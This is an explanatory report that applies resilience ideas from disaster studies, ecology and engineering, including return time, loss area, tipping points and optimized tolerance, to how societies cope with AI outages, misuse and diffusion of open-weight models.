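# Resilience concepts from ecology, engineering and disaster studies applied to AI

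## What resilience means and how the word came into AI policy

Resilience is the ability of a system to withstand, absorb, recover from or adapt to disturbance. Engineers, ecologists, psychologists and disaster planners use the word in slightly different ways, and writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed it from all of them. They apply it mostly to whole societies, calling a country resilient to AI if it can withstand the accidents, misuse and upheaval that AI brings and still carry on with what matters to it. They have also borrowed more specific ideas, such as keeping spare parts, watching for early-warning signals or copying the immune system. How many of these ideas suit AI is an open question.

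### One outage, three questions

Suppose a widely used AI service fails for a whole day. Shorter failures happen often. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex went down for many users worldwide, and full recovery took several hours. According to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*, complaints to the tracking site Downdetector peaked above 70,000 by some counts, and OpenAI attributed the failure to a routing error. A narrower fault on 11 November affected logins, sign-ups and several features for about 10 hours, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*.

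An engineer would measure resilience by how long the service takes to return to normal. The monitoring firm IsDown counted 45 OpenAI incidents in the 90 days to late October, with a median length of just under two hours, so by this measure an all-day failure would be unusually bad.

An ecologist would ask how much failure the whole arrangement can take before it turns into a different one. After one day-long outage, or after a fifth, people may come back to the chatbot, or they may switch permanently to another supplier or to the way they worked before.

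A disaster planner would first ask what the people who depended on the service could not do that day, how much it mattered, and whether anyone had kept another way of doing it. The speed of the repair is a poor measure of the harm, because the worst harm may occur in the first hour and may fall on someone who has never opened ChatGPT but was waiting for an answer from an office that relies on it.

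### The basic vocabulary

Disaster planners have the most settled terms. An expert working group of the UN General Assembly agreed on a list in November 2016, which the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) now publishes. The definitions of hazard and exposure below follow the United Nations' *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), and those of vulnerability and resilience follow UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) and *Resilience* (2017). Robustness and adaptive capacity come from engineering and from the study of social and ecological systems. The example compares two firms whose customer service chatbots run on the failed service. The first firm has kept a few experienced staff to answer the telephones, while the second has let all of them go.

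| Term | Meaning | In the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm, damage or disruption | The failure of the service |
| Exposure | The situation of people and assets that lie where the hazard can strike | Both firms send their customers' questions to the service |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make people, assets or systems more susceptible to the hazard's impacts | Nobody at the second firm can answer a customer unaided |
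| Robustness | Keeping a function going under a stated range of disturbances without having to change | A third firm sends every question to two suppliers at once and goes on answering when one fails |
| Resilience | The ability to resist, absorb, accommodate, adapt to, transform and recover from a hazard's effects in good time, while preserving or restoring essential functions | The first firm takes the urgent calls by telephone and clears the rest the next day |
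| Adaptive capacity | The ability to change rules, skills and structures in response to new conditions | The second firm has the money, the authority and the people to rebuild a telephone team afterwards |

The entry for robustness limits it to a "stated range", which for the third firm is the loss of one supplier. On 3 September, two rivals of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, also reported problems around the same time. A firm that relied on two of these three suppliers could have faced a disruption outside the range it had planned for.

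The UN list has no separate entry for adaptive capacity. The closest term is coping capacity, which the UN defines as the ability to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources already available. A firm can cope well without adapting well. For example, a firm that relies on two veteran employees to get through every outage may never train a third.

The UN list also combines these terms in its definition of disaster risk, which is the potential loss over a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The UN does not specify the function, so the definition is too loose to calculate with, but it does rule out the common mistake of judging the size of a disaster by the size of the hazard alone. Both firms face the same outage on the same day, but only one suffers what could be called a small commercial disaster.

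Some of this vocabulary needs adapting for AI. The UN defines exposure by location, as people and buildings in hazard-prone areas, which can be mapped. Exposure to an AI service depends on software and contracts, and a firm may not know that a product it bought sends its questions to ChatGPT. The UN definition of hazard includes human activity but excludes armed conflict and related unrest, so it is little help in dealing with adversaries who choose when to attack.

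### Why attention moved from developers to society

The outage is a problem of dependence on a few suppliers. Much of the writing on AI resilience starts from a different problem, that AI capabilities may spread to so many actors that no small group of developers can control their use. This report calls capabilities that have spread this widely "diffused AI capabilities."

How AI capabilities spread depends on who holds the model. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. The developer cannot recall those copies, and a user with some skill can retrain one until it no longer refuses harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper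 and Mindermann, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. On that estimate, capabilities that a leading laboratory keeps behind safeguards today may be available without them within about a year.

The estimate is based on common benchmarks, and the same document warns of persistent gaps between benchmark results and what systems do reliably in practice. The lag in actual harm could therefore be longer than the lag in scores, but it would have to be much longer to change the argument.

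In the UN's terms, a developer's safeguards act on the hazard. When nobody can control the hazard any longer, a society can still reduce its exposure and vulnerability and build its capacity. For example, it can patch critical software faster or have the companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders, and neither measure requires knowing which model an attacker used. These measures deal with what the UN calls residual risk, which remains even when effective reduction measures are in place and requires a society to maintain its capacity for emergency response and recovery.

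Developers still matter because they decide what goes into a model before its release. Casper and Mindermann say that filtering training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove afterwards. Diffusion also has a benefit, since a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would hardly have noticed the outage of 3 September. But a fraudster can download the same model, and nobody can then switch it off.

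### How the word travelled

Graveline and Germain (2022), in *Disaster Risk Resilience*, collect definitions of resilience by discipline. In mathematics, physics and engineering, the word covers both a material's ability to bend or resist without breaking and the speed at which it returns to equilibrium. The ecologist C. S. Holling adopted the word in 1973 for the persistence of living systems under disturbance, and later called this ecological resilience to distinguish it from engineering resilience. By 2005 researchers who studied people and ecosystems together had added self-organisation, learning and adaptation, a large step because a forest does not deliberately learn from a fire.

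Disaster researchers long treated resilience as the opposite of vulnerability. According to Graveline and Germain, they first defined it as the ability to resist, bounce back, cope and recover quickly. But a town can bounce back onto the same floodplain, behind the same low wall. This is why the current UN definition includes the verbs "adapt to" and "transform", and why people use the slogan "build back better", which means using reconstruction to lessen the next disaster.

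In security policy, resilience came to mean mainly the resilience of the state. Erica Lonergan argued in 2021 for an American grand strategy of anticipating and withstanding disruptive events and quickly restoring key functions, and Lonergan (2025) makes the case again in *Resilience in American Strategy Is More Important Than Ever*. The Atlantic Council's *Resilience first* goes further and treats resilience as the foundation of military and diplomatic power. Political critics see the spread of the term as a way for governments to pass risks on to citizens. By the time the word reached AI, people were already using it for materials, ecosystems, communities and states.

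### A description or a goal

In *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience* (2007), Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax distinguish between descriptive and normative uses of the term. Resilience can describe how a system behaves under disturbance, whether or not that behaviour is welcome, or it can refer to something people ought to bring about. Bad states can be resilient in the descriptive sense. A polluted lake may stay murky for years after the pollution stops. A fraud ring that loses its accounts on one AI service and is working on another by the evening is resilient in the same sense as a hospital that recovers quickly from a disruption.

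The second firm in the outage is a less obvious case. Its dependence on the chatbot is quite resilient in the descriptive sense. Each time the service fails, OpenAI's engineers repair it within a few hours, and the firm goes back to working as it did without rebuilding its telephone team. These quick repairs may be part of why the firm stays vulnerable to the one failure that lasts a day.

The UN definition mixes the two senses. "Recover" is descriptive, but "essential" is at least partly a value judgment, because someone has to decide which functions are essential. The firm's managers, its customers and its former telephone staff might well disagree about that.

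### How AI policy used the word in 2026

The most ambitious use of the term came in March 2026, when *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, from the American policy research institute RAND, proposed resilience as the central goal of public policy on AI. The paper defines resilience as "the ability to withstand shocks, adapt, and recover" (RAND, 2026). It applies lessons from engineering, psychology and ecology to the economy, to individuals and communities, and to national security. RAND contrasts resilience with doing nothing, which it regards as the failed policy on social media, and with the current practice of waiting to see what AI does.

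This reasoning is attractive because experts disagree strongly about how fast AI will advance, and policymakers can adopt a policy that helps under many forecasts without waiting for them to agree. But withstanding, adapting and recovering are separate abilities that compete for money. The second firm could pay for a faster repair or for a telephone team, and it cannot choose between them using the definition alone.

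Within a few months, other RAND authors used the word differently. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI ecosystem itself more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from a conflict over AI and American progress continues undisturbed. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as a competitive asset because, where AI accidents are normal, a country that handles them slightly better than its rivals may pull ahead as the small advantages compound. One policy might serve all these ends, but a country could also protect its data centres very well and leave its hospitals without a fallback.

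In July, the Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, promoted "societal resilience" to a fourth area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control. It complements the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition of that report also has a section on building societal resilience. Casper and Mindermann say the Consensus added the area because growing misuse and malfunctions show that prevention is not enough. They describe it as monitoring, preparation, hardening and response. Hardening is close to robustness, but this short description omits recovery, which is central to the engineering sense of resilience. The glossary defines sixteen terms, from "specification" to "artificial superintelligence", but not resilience. The companion report on AI agents (systems that act with little human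 oversight) lists "adversarial resilience" among its principles for managing the risks of agents, so the same publication applies the word both to society and to the software whose risks society must prepare for.

Resilience has another meaning in psychology. *The Essays*, from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, applies the word largely to people. The centre asked experts which cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities people must cultivate to be resilient as AI changes their lives.

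Businesses do not entirely agree on what resilience means either. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports the views of more than 50 experts. For a backup team, resilience meant restoring a system after an AI agent had deleted something; for a security team, treating the agent as a new kind of identity; and for a governance team, having proof to show a regulator. The article is trade journalism, not a sampled survey, and people who respond to journalists' calls for comment often have a product to sell. Still, most of the experts framed resilience from their own discipline, as one would expect with a word that arrived from several places at once.

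### A test for borrowed notions

It seems more useful to examine each borrowed concept of resilience separately than to rely on a single official definition. The UN has a careful definition, but it uses six verbs to describe what a resilient system does. For each concept, the questions are what mechanism makes it work in its home field and whether that mechanism exists in societies that use AI.

Recovery is an easy example. A bent spring returns to its shape because bending stores energy in the metal, and that energy pulls it back unless it has been bent too far. The service outage is similar because the engineers know the earlier working configuration and can restore it. It therefore makes sense to ask how fast the service comes back, and a shorter time is an improvement, whatever else the second firm ought to be doing.

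Now suppose the disturbance is the release of an open-weight model that is good at breaking into computers. People remember the state before the release, but nobody can restore it because nobody can collect the copies. A hospital can recover its files after an attack if it kept backups, but society cannot go back to being free of such attackers. A plan that measures success by the speed of return does not address the next attack with the same model. The same notion of resilience can therefore pass the test for one AI-related shock and fail it for another, so anyone judging it has to specify the shock.

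## Recovering quickly or staying intact: engineering and ecological resilience

C. S. Holling distinguished between engineering and ecological resilience. A system has engineering resilience if it returns quickly to its previous state after a disturbance, and ecological resilience if it can be pushed far from that state and remain the same kind of system. The two need different measures, and improving one can damage the other. This distinction helps explain why speed of recovery is a sensible measure for an outage but not for the release of an open-weight hacking model.

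### A forest that persists by fluctuating

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) criticized ecologists' habit, inherited from physics, of studying systems close to equilibrium. This approach suits a machine that does one job in predictable conditions better than it suits a forest or a fish stock, which weather, fire and new species keep pushing away from equilibrium. Holling therefore distinguished stability from resilience. Stability meant the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system was more stable the faster it returned and the less it fluctuated. Resilience meant the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships between populations.

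His main example was the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of fir and spruce in eastern Canada. Holling counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s, with the insect exceedingly rare in between. In the decades between outbreaks, balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. Once the fir is mature, a run of dry years lets the budworm multiply faster than its predators and parasites can kill it. The caterpillars destroy the mature fir and then collapse for lack of food, which lets spruce and birch recover while young fir grows back. The system is very unstable, yet the same species persist. Holling argued that they persist because of the fluctuations, since without outbreaks the fir would exclude its competitors.

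Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, turned this account into equations. Ludwig, a mathematician, wrote the first version after a one-hour lecture that contained no numbers. If B is the density of budworm, then

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²)

The part before the minus sign is growth at rate r, which slows as B approaches K, the density that the foliage can feed. The part after it is predation by birds, which largely ignore budworm when it is rare, learn to hunt it as it becomes common, and eat no more than a maximum β however common it gets. The density at which they begin to fill up is set by α. For suitable values, growth and predation balance at two stable densities, one low and one high. As the trees grow over decades, the low balance eventually disappears, and the budworm population, which can multiply several hundredfold in a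 few years, jumps to the high one.

Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the two properties their present names. He linked engineering resilience to fail-safe design and ecological resilience to what he called "safe-fail" design. He traced the disagreement to the factual question of whether a system has more than one stable state. If it has only one, the system always returns to it eventually, so the only things to measure are resistance and speed of return.

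### Measuring recovery

Near a stable equilibrium, a small displacement shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. It decays as e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a negative number. The return time, 1/|λ|, is how long the displacement takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its original size. If λ is −0.5 per day, the return time is two days, and about 14 per cent of the displacement remains after four. In a system with many variables, λ is the rate for the component that recovers most slowly.

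Ecologists usually credit this use of the word resilience to Stuart Pimm. Ecologists had long disputed whether complex ecosystems are more stable, and Pimm (1984), in *The complexity and stability of ecosystems*, attributed the dispute to the many meanings they had given "complexity" and "stability". His own definition did not end the confusion, because his "resilience" is close to what Holling had called stability.

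Return time leaves out how bad things got. Engineers who study earthquakes care about that too, and in 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure that combines depth and duration. They plot the quality of a community's infrastructure, Q(t), as a percentage of normal, and add up the shortfall from the moment of the earthquake, t₀, until recovery is complete at t₁:

loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

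Suppose a service drops to 40 per cent of normal and engineers repair it at a steady rate over 10 days. The shortfall is a triangle 60 points high and 10 days long, so the loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percent-days. If another service drops only to 80 per cent but takes 30 days to repair, the loss is ½ × 20 × 30, which is also 300 percent-days.

A hospital that needs at least 60 per cent of its usual computing to work safely would be in danger for about the first three days of the deep failure, but never during the shallow one. A shop might prefer the deep failure if its customers forgive a bad week more readily than a month of slow answers. The loss area is still useful for comparing repairs of the same service, but anyone who uses it to compare different failures should also report the lowest level of service in each.

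The area is also a well-defined measure only if performance eventually returns to normal. If a service settles permanently at 90 per cent of normal, it loses another 10 percent-days every day, so the total depends on when the analyst stops counting.

### A system with two stable states

Measuring ecological resilience requires some idea of where the system would stop coming back. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, explain this with simple equations in one variable. A close relative of theirs is

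dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Let x be the clarity of a lake, where 1 is clear and −1 is murky, and let h be outside conditions, where more negative values mean more phosphorus from farms and sewage. This equation shows the relevant behaviour, although no real lake follows it.

At h = 0 the lake has stable states at 1 and −1, and an unstable state at 0, which is the threshold between them. If a storm stirs up mud and pushes x from 1 down to 0.2, the lake becomes clear again, but if it pushes x to −0.1, the lake stays murky. Everything above 0 is the basin of attraction of the clear state (Holling called it the "domain of attraction"). The relevant width of this basin is the distance from 1 to the threshold.

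Phosphorus changes the basin itself. As h falls, the clear state and the threshold move towards each other until they meet and vanish at h ≈ −0.385, a point called a fold. Setting the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², to zero gives x = 1/√3, and solving for h then gives −2/(3√3). A mirror-image fold at h ≈ +0.385 removes the murky state. The table follows a lake whose phosphorus rises slowly and then falls again.

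| Conditions | h | Stable states | Threshold | Where the lake rests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| More phosphorus | −0.3 | −1.13 and 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Past the fold | −0.4 | −1.16 only | none | −1.16 |
| Phosphorus back to its old level | 0 | −1 and 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Conditions far better than at the start | 0.4 | 1.16 only | none | 1.16 |

The lake starts clear and ends up murky, even though conditions are the same at the start and the end (h = 0). This is hysteresis, meaning that the shift persists after its cause is removed. To get the clear lake back, its managers must improve conditions well beyond the original level or push the lake's state across the threshold, for instance by restocking fish.

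The lake's appearance changed little before the fold. At h = −0.3 it had lost about a fifth of its clarity, but the distance to the threshold had shrunk from 1 to 0.45. Ludwig and his co-authors compare this to loading weight on top of a raft, which floats much as before until a small movement by the passengers tips it over. They call such an abrupt change a hard loss of stability.

Holling had already proposed in 1973 that resilience needs two measurements, the size of the basin, which limits how large a push the system can take, and the amount the underlying forces would have to change before the basin disappeared. In the lake at h = −0.3, the first is 0.45 in clarity and the second is 0.085 in h. AI can push a society temporarily or change its underlying conditions permanently.

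### Fast recovery in a narrow basin

It is tempting to assume that a system that bounces back quickly must be far from collapse. A small change to the equation shows why this does not follow:

dx/dt = r(x − x³/w²)

The stable states are now at w and −w, the threshold is still at 0, and the return time near either stable state is 1/(2r). So r alone sets the speed of recovery, and w alone sets the width of the basin.

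A quick system with r = 5 and w = 0.2 has a return time of 0.1, while a slow one with r = 0.1 and w = 2 has a return time of 5. If both are pushed down by 0.1, the quick system recovers almost at once and the slow one takes many times as long. If both are pushed down by 0.3, the slow system still recovers, but the quick one crosses its threshold and never returns. Someone who had seen only small disturbances would wrongly expect the quick system to withstand large ones better. Typical repair times at an AI company mostly reflect small disturbances, so they could mislead in the same way.

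In their appendix, Ludwig and colleagues note that even a system that usually recovers quickly may recover slowly from a large disturbance that leaves it close to the threshold, where the forces pulling it back are weak. Slow recovery can therefore be a sign of a nearby tipping point, which is the idea behind critical slowing down. But return time measured near the equilibrium may not reveal that tipping point.

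In Holling's 1996 examples, managers kept a system steady in ways that made it less able to persist. In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide against the budworm. Fewer trees died, the pulp mills had wood, and companies built more mills. But moderate infestation continued over larger and more uniform areas of ageing forest, which left the forest open to a worse outbreak than any before. In the late 1970s, an inventory in New Brunswick showed too little harvestable wood for the existing mills, partly because of past logging.

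Cattle ranching on African grassland had a similar result. Wild herds grazed intensely and then moved on, which allowed deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses to persist. Ranched cattle grazed steadily and moderately, which favoured more productive grasses that could not survive a drought, so the land could turn to shrub when drought came.

Holling looked for counterexamples and found one in warm-blooded animals. Birds and mammals hold their body temperature almost constant, and by his figures they survive an internal range of only about 20 degrees Celsius, compared with about 40 for cold-blooded land animals. They have flourished despite this narrower basin. Several overlapping mechanisms keep them inside it, and their steady temperature lets them stay active where a lizard could not. A narrow basin may therefore be acceptable if the controls are very reliable. The foresters, by contrast,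 depended on a single method of control, whose costs rose with the price of oil.

### How to tell whether a second regime exists

Much of the field evidence that an ecosystem can have several regimes comes from ecosystems that changed abruptly under human pressure and did not recover when that pressure ended. In the Great Lakes, intensive fishing before 1930 was followed by the collapse of sturgeon, herring and whitefish in particular lakes, and Holling reports that none of these stocks recovered when fishing eased. Sturgeon breed slowly, so their failure to recover proves little. The Lake Erie herring are better evidence because they declined in the early 1920s, before the worst of the pollution. On dry rangeland in the western United States, a 17-year experiment found that removing cattle did not restore the grass once trees had taken most of the water.

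Holling admitted that his sample was biased and that few cases had good long-term records. Some greatly disturbed systems had recovered fully. Lakes that stopped receiving sewage gradually returned to less extreme conditions, though nutrients stored in the mud slowed their recovery.

The budworm is a doubtful example of a population with two stable densities. Royama (1984), in *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana*, reanalysed data from the long New Brunswick field study that had supported this idea and saw a single, roughly regular oscillation with an average period of about 35 years. In his interpretation, outbreaks come from a delayed interaction between the insect and its natural enemies, probably diseases and parasites, and do not require the population to escape from a low stable state.

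The low state was thought to exist because birds kept budworm numbers down, an idea ecologists call the predator pit. *Avian Predation in a Declining Outbreak Population of the Spruce Budworm* (Régnière, Venier and Welsh, 2021) reports an experiment that measured bird predation directly. In the late 1980s, the researchers enclosed eight mature trees in Quebec in netting and compared budworm survival inside and outside. As density fell from about 100 larvae per kilogram of foliage to less than one, the share of budworm that birds killed rose from negligible to over 98 per cent.

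This shows that birds can devastate a sparse budworm population, but it does not establish a predator pit. The population was already collapsing, and the researchers had expected birds drawn by the outbreak to speed up a decline that other causes had begun. To show that birds hold budworm at a low, stable density, researchers would also need to observe them doing so in the years between outbreaks.

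The dispute has practical consequences. Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues (2016), in *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm (Lepidoptera: Tortricidae) Population Ecology*, find no broad consensus after more than 65 years of intensive research and hundreds of articles. If two stable densities exist, it makes sense to attack small populations before they grow to the higher density. If the population simply oscillates, foresters may do better to protect the most valuable trees and wait for the outbreak to end. Under a third hypothesis, forestry itself is to blame, which implies planting a different mixture of trees. Recent research supports parts of all three.

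A slow recovery can also look like a shift to a second regime. In the 1997 grazing model, a brief period of grazing can cause the grass to collapse, and the woody vegetation that replaces it seems permanent in the short term. The grass eventually returns because the system has only one stable state.

### Four AI shocks

An outage of an AI model is the simplest case, since engineers can restore the earlier state and most users want it back. A total failure of two hours, about the median length of the OpenAI incidents described earlier, is a loss of roughly 8 percent-days, and one of a full day is a loss of 100. Return time and loss area are sensible measures here, and they don't require assuming a second regime. The exception is a customer who might leave for good after repeated failures, because repair times don't measure how many outages that customer will tolerate.

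A wave of AI-enabled fraud also follows an earlier level of fraud that almost everyone would like to return to, but the tools remain after the wave has passed. In the lake model, the wave is a push on x and the spread of the tools is a change in h. Banks may still bring losses down to the old level by adding checks, even though the earlier conditions have not returned.

Fraud could plausibly have two regimes, through a mechanism that resembles the predation term in the budworm equation. Investigators, like birds, have limited capacity. If fraud grows beyond it, each fraudster's chance of getting caught falls, which encourages more fraud and keeps investigators overwhelmed. Fraud might then stay high even after the original wave ended. This is an assumption for now, but a regulator could test it by checking whether the proportion of cases solved drops sharply as the number of cases rises.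 Even a sharp drop would show only that the mechanism is present, and the fraud might still subside.

A lasting loss of trust in recorded evidence is harder to classify. Previously, most people usually accepted a clear video as a record of what happened. It is debatable whether all of that trust should be restored, because people could doctor photographs and edit film misleadingly long before AI, and some of the trust was misplaced. Courts need to be able to rely on genuine recordings, which is a narrower aim. Distrust could sustain itself. If judges and viewers discount every recording, people have less reason to pay for cameras that certify their footage, and uncertified footage deserves less trust. Trust might equally rise and fall smoothly with the share of fakes in circulation. The two possibilities call for different spending, since a modest certification programme would achieve something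 if trust changes smoothly, but could fail completely if distrust sustains itself and the programme is too small to break the cycle.

The replacement of entry-level work is the strongest candidate for hysteresis. Junior lawyers and programmers do routine tasks partly so that they can become senior. If firms give those tasks to AI for long enough, fewer experienced people will be left to train anyone, so a firm that later wanted to hire juniors again might not be able to. But this could also be a slow return like the one in the grazing model. If training a new generation takes fifteen years and then works, there is one regime with a long return time. A return may not be desirable, because few people would miss the routine tasks themselves. They would miss the wages and the training, which an employer or a government might be able to provide in another form.

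### Whether AI is a regime shift

One can use these ideas to argue that AI is a regime shift and that recovery is therefore the wrong aim. The argument starts from the claim that nobody can take back AI capabilities once they have spread. This is very nearly true of open-weight models, because copies cannot be recalled. In the model's terms, h has moved and will stay where it is.

The argument then requires the change to be large enough to push society past a fold, and a permanent change may be too small to do that. If h drops to −0.2 and stays there, the lake settles at 0.88 instead of 1. It is permanently less clear, but it is still a clear lake in the same basin. Many lasting effects of AI could be of this kind, such as a somewhat higher rate of fraud or somewhat more expensive verification, and these should not be called regime shifts.

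It also requires feedbacks that hold the new pattern in place. One candidate comes from Brian Arthur's economic work on competing technologies, which Holling mentioned in 1996. When a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, a market can settle on any of several outcomes and stay there. This is a good reason to expect that dependence on AI suppliers could be hard to reverse. It applies less to fraud or courtroom evidence, which would need different feedbacks.

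The argument's final step, from "the old state is not coming back" to "recovery is the wrong aim", goes too far, because a function can be recovered even when the old state cannot. If work, evidence and security all changed irreversibly tomorrow, hospitals would still lose their computers from time to time, and it would still matter how quickly they got them back. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that governments should not plan around a return to the old arrangements in areas where a shift has happened. There they may need transformability, the ability to create a different system when the existing one can no longer be kept.

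Ecologists' own difficulties are a strong reason not to be confident in the middle of this argument. They could count the insect, put trees in cages and consult records of several outbreaks, yet they still disagree about whether the insect has two stable densities. Researchers studying AI and society have much less to work with. Ludwig and colleagues faced the same problem with the Baltic Sea, which may be close to a lasting shift because of phosphorus. They had to rely on analogies because there is no second Baltic to compare it with, and nobody would deliberately cause the shift to find out.

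The best evidence from fisheries and rangeland came from removing the pressure and watching what happened. If nobody can recall AI models, nobody can run that test on a whole society. The inability to recall them makes the argument's starting point strong, but it also makes the claim about feedbacks very hard to check. Researchers could run smaller tests, such as having a school stop using chatbots for a year or a firm end a contract and try to rebuild its telephone team, to see whether the old skills return and how long that takes. The results would apply to schools and firms, but might not generalize to the whole country.

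AI may still be a regime shift. The 1997 article conceded that readers might dismiss its models as speculation, and answered that prudent decisions have to allow for several plausible hypotheses. Prudence in fishing mostly means catching fewer fish, but what it means for AI is less obvious, because mistakes in either direction do harm. A government that wrongly decided entry-level training was gone for good might stop funding it and so cause the loss it had assumed. One that wrongly expected the jobs to come back by themselves could wait until there was nobody left to teach. Keeping a reasonable number of training places open makes sense in either case, because it keeps the profession further from a threshold if there is one and shortens the recovery if there is not.

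## Resilience of what, to what, and for whom

Anyone who calls a system resilient should be able to say which part of it has to survive and what it has to survive. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) asked for this in *From Metaphor to Measurement* because practitioners kept asking how to measure resilience, which can't be measured until both are specified.

### Sheep, goats and shrubs

One of their cases is the dry rangeland of western New South Wales, where graziers have raised sheep for wool since the late nineteenth century. Grass and shrubs compete there, and fire favours the grass because it burns only the dead shoots of dormant grass but seriously damages shrubs. Heavy grazing removes the grass that would carry a fire, so the shrubs spread. Beyond a certain density of shrubs, the grass is too sparse to burn even if the grazier removes every animal, and the land stays shrubby until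 the shrubs grow old and die. Carpenter and colleagues therefore measure the resilience of wool production by how much grass root the land can lose before it turns to shrubland, an amount that shrinks as shrubs increase.

The answer changes if the question is about livestock farming instead of wool. In the 1990s goats, which eat shrubs, went from having almost no commercial value to being worth more than sheep, and some graziers switched to them. Land too shrubby for a wool business could therefore still support a livestock business. Carpenter and colleagues thought livestock farming there was likely to be resilient, although shrubs that goats avoid may eventually take over.

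Naming the disturbance matters just as much, because a system protected against one disturbance can still be harmed by another. In 1971, authorities in Wisconsin finished diverting sewage away from Lake Mendota, which had turned murky. The water improved only slightly, because phosphorus from fertilizer, dairy herds and spreading suburbs had replaced the phosphorus from sewage.

Once someone has specified both the clear water and the pulses of phosphorus that threaten it, resilience can be measured as the distance to the threshold, as in the earlier lake model, but in units of phosphorus concentration. That threshold is hard to observe in a real lake, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest using the phosphorus in the surrounding soil, which agencies often measure anyway. Soil rich in phosphorus narrows the clear state's basin of attraction and makes large pulses more likely when storms wash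 soil into the lake.

### For whom, when, where and why

Farmers add most of the phosphorus to such lakes, but everyone who drinks, fishes or swims there bears the loss. A policy that keeps farming profitable may increase the farmers' resilience but reduce the swimmers'. Geographers added the question "for whom?" because of conflicts like this. Cutter (2016) notes in *Resilience to What?* that the word's different meanings influence what researchers and officials measure and decide. Meerow, Newell and Stults (2016) also ask when, where and why in *Defining urban resilience*.

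The time frame matters because a society can gain resilience in one period at the expense of the next. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of iron axes, which probably helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest and grow more food. But once too little forest remained, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil.

The answers to these questions can conflict. *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?* (Meerow and Newell, 2016) uses real maps of Los Angeles to compare two hypothetical plans for new green space. A public works department wants to absorb stormwater, so it gives priority to neighbourhoods with the most land in flood zones. A charity wants stronger communities, so it gives priority to neighbourhoods with the least accessible park space per person. Neighbourhoods that ranked high in one plan tended to rank low in the other. Both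 organisations could truthfully say that they were making Los Angeles more resilient, though a resident might gain a park under only one of the plans.

### Specified and general resilience

The stormwater plan is meant to provide specified resilience, the resilience of a named function to a named shock. General resilience is resilience to shocks of any kind, foreseen or not. The two can conflict. In an example Meerow and Newell take from earlier work on cities, an electricity system that ran entirely on wind might suit present concerns about energy and climate, but a mixed system, even one with some fossil fuels, would adjust more easily to unexpected changes.

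The theory of highly optimized tolerance explains how tuning a system to expected shocks can leave it fragile to others. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrate it with an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which holds a tree or stands empty. One spark lands. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield Y is what remains on average:

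Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of cells with trees, and ⟨f⟩ is the average share of cells that burn.

If the trees stand at random, the yield rises with density only until about 59 per cent of the cells are full. Around that density the separate clumps join into one that spans the grid, and in a denser forest a single spark can burn most of the trees. A planner who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle made sparks most likely near one corner, then added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This produced a dense forest with a yield above 0.9, divided by firebreaks into small patches where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare.

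But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. And if sparks start to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because the planner left the biggest patches where few sparks were expected. A randomly planted forest yields much less, but it has neither weakness.

In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a version of the model and found that the best patch size in two dimensions is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local likelihood of a spark. To see how much harm a wrong forecast does, suppose a forest has two equal halves, and sparks are forecast to be eight times as likely in the north. The best plan has patches of size 1 in the north and 4 in the south. With the same total length of firebreak, a planner who ignored the forecast could make patches of about size 1.8 everywhere.

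| Plan | Average fire if the forecast is right | Average fire if the two halves swap |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tuned to the forecast | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Equal patches | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Tuning the forest reduces the average fire by a quarter if the forecast is right and roughly doubles it if the forecast is exactly wrong. A planner who cares only about the average should tune if the chance of an exactly wrong forecast is below about one in five, but with AI, nobody knows that chance.

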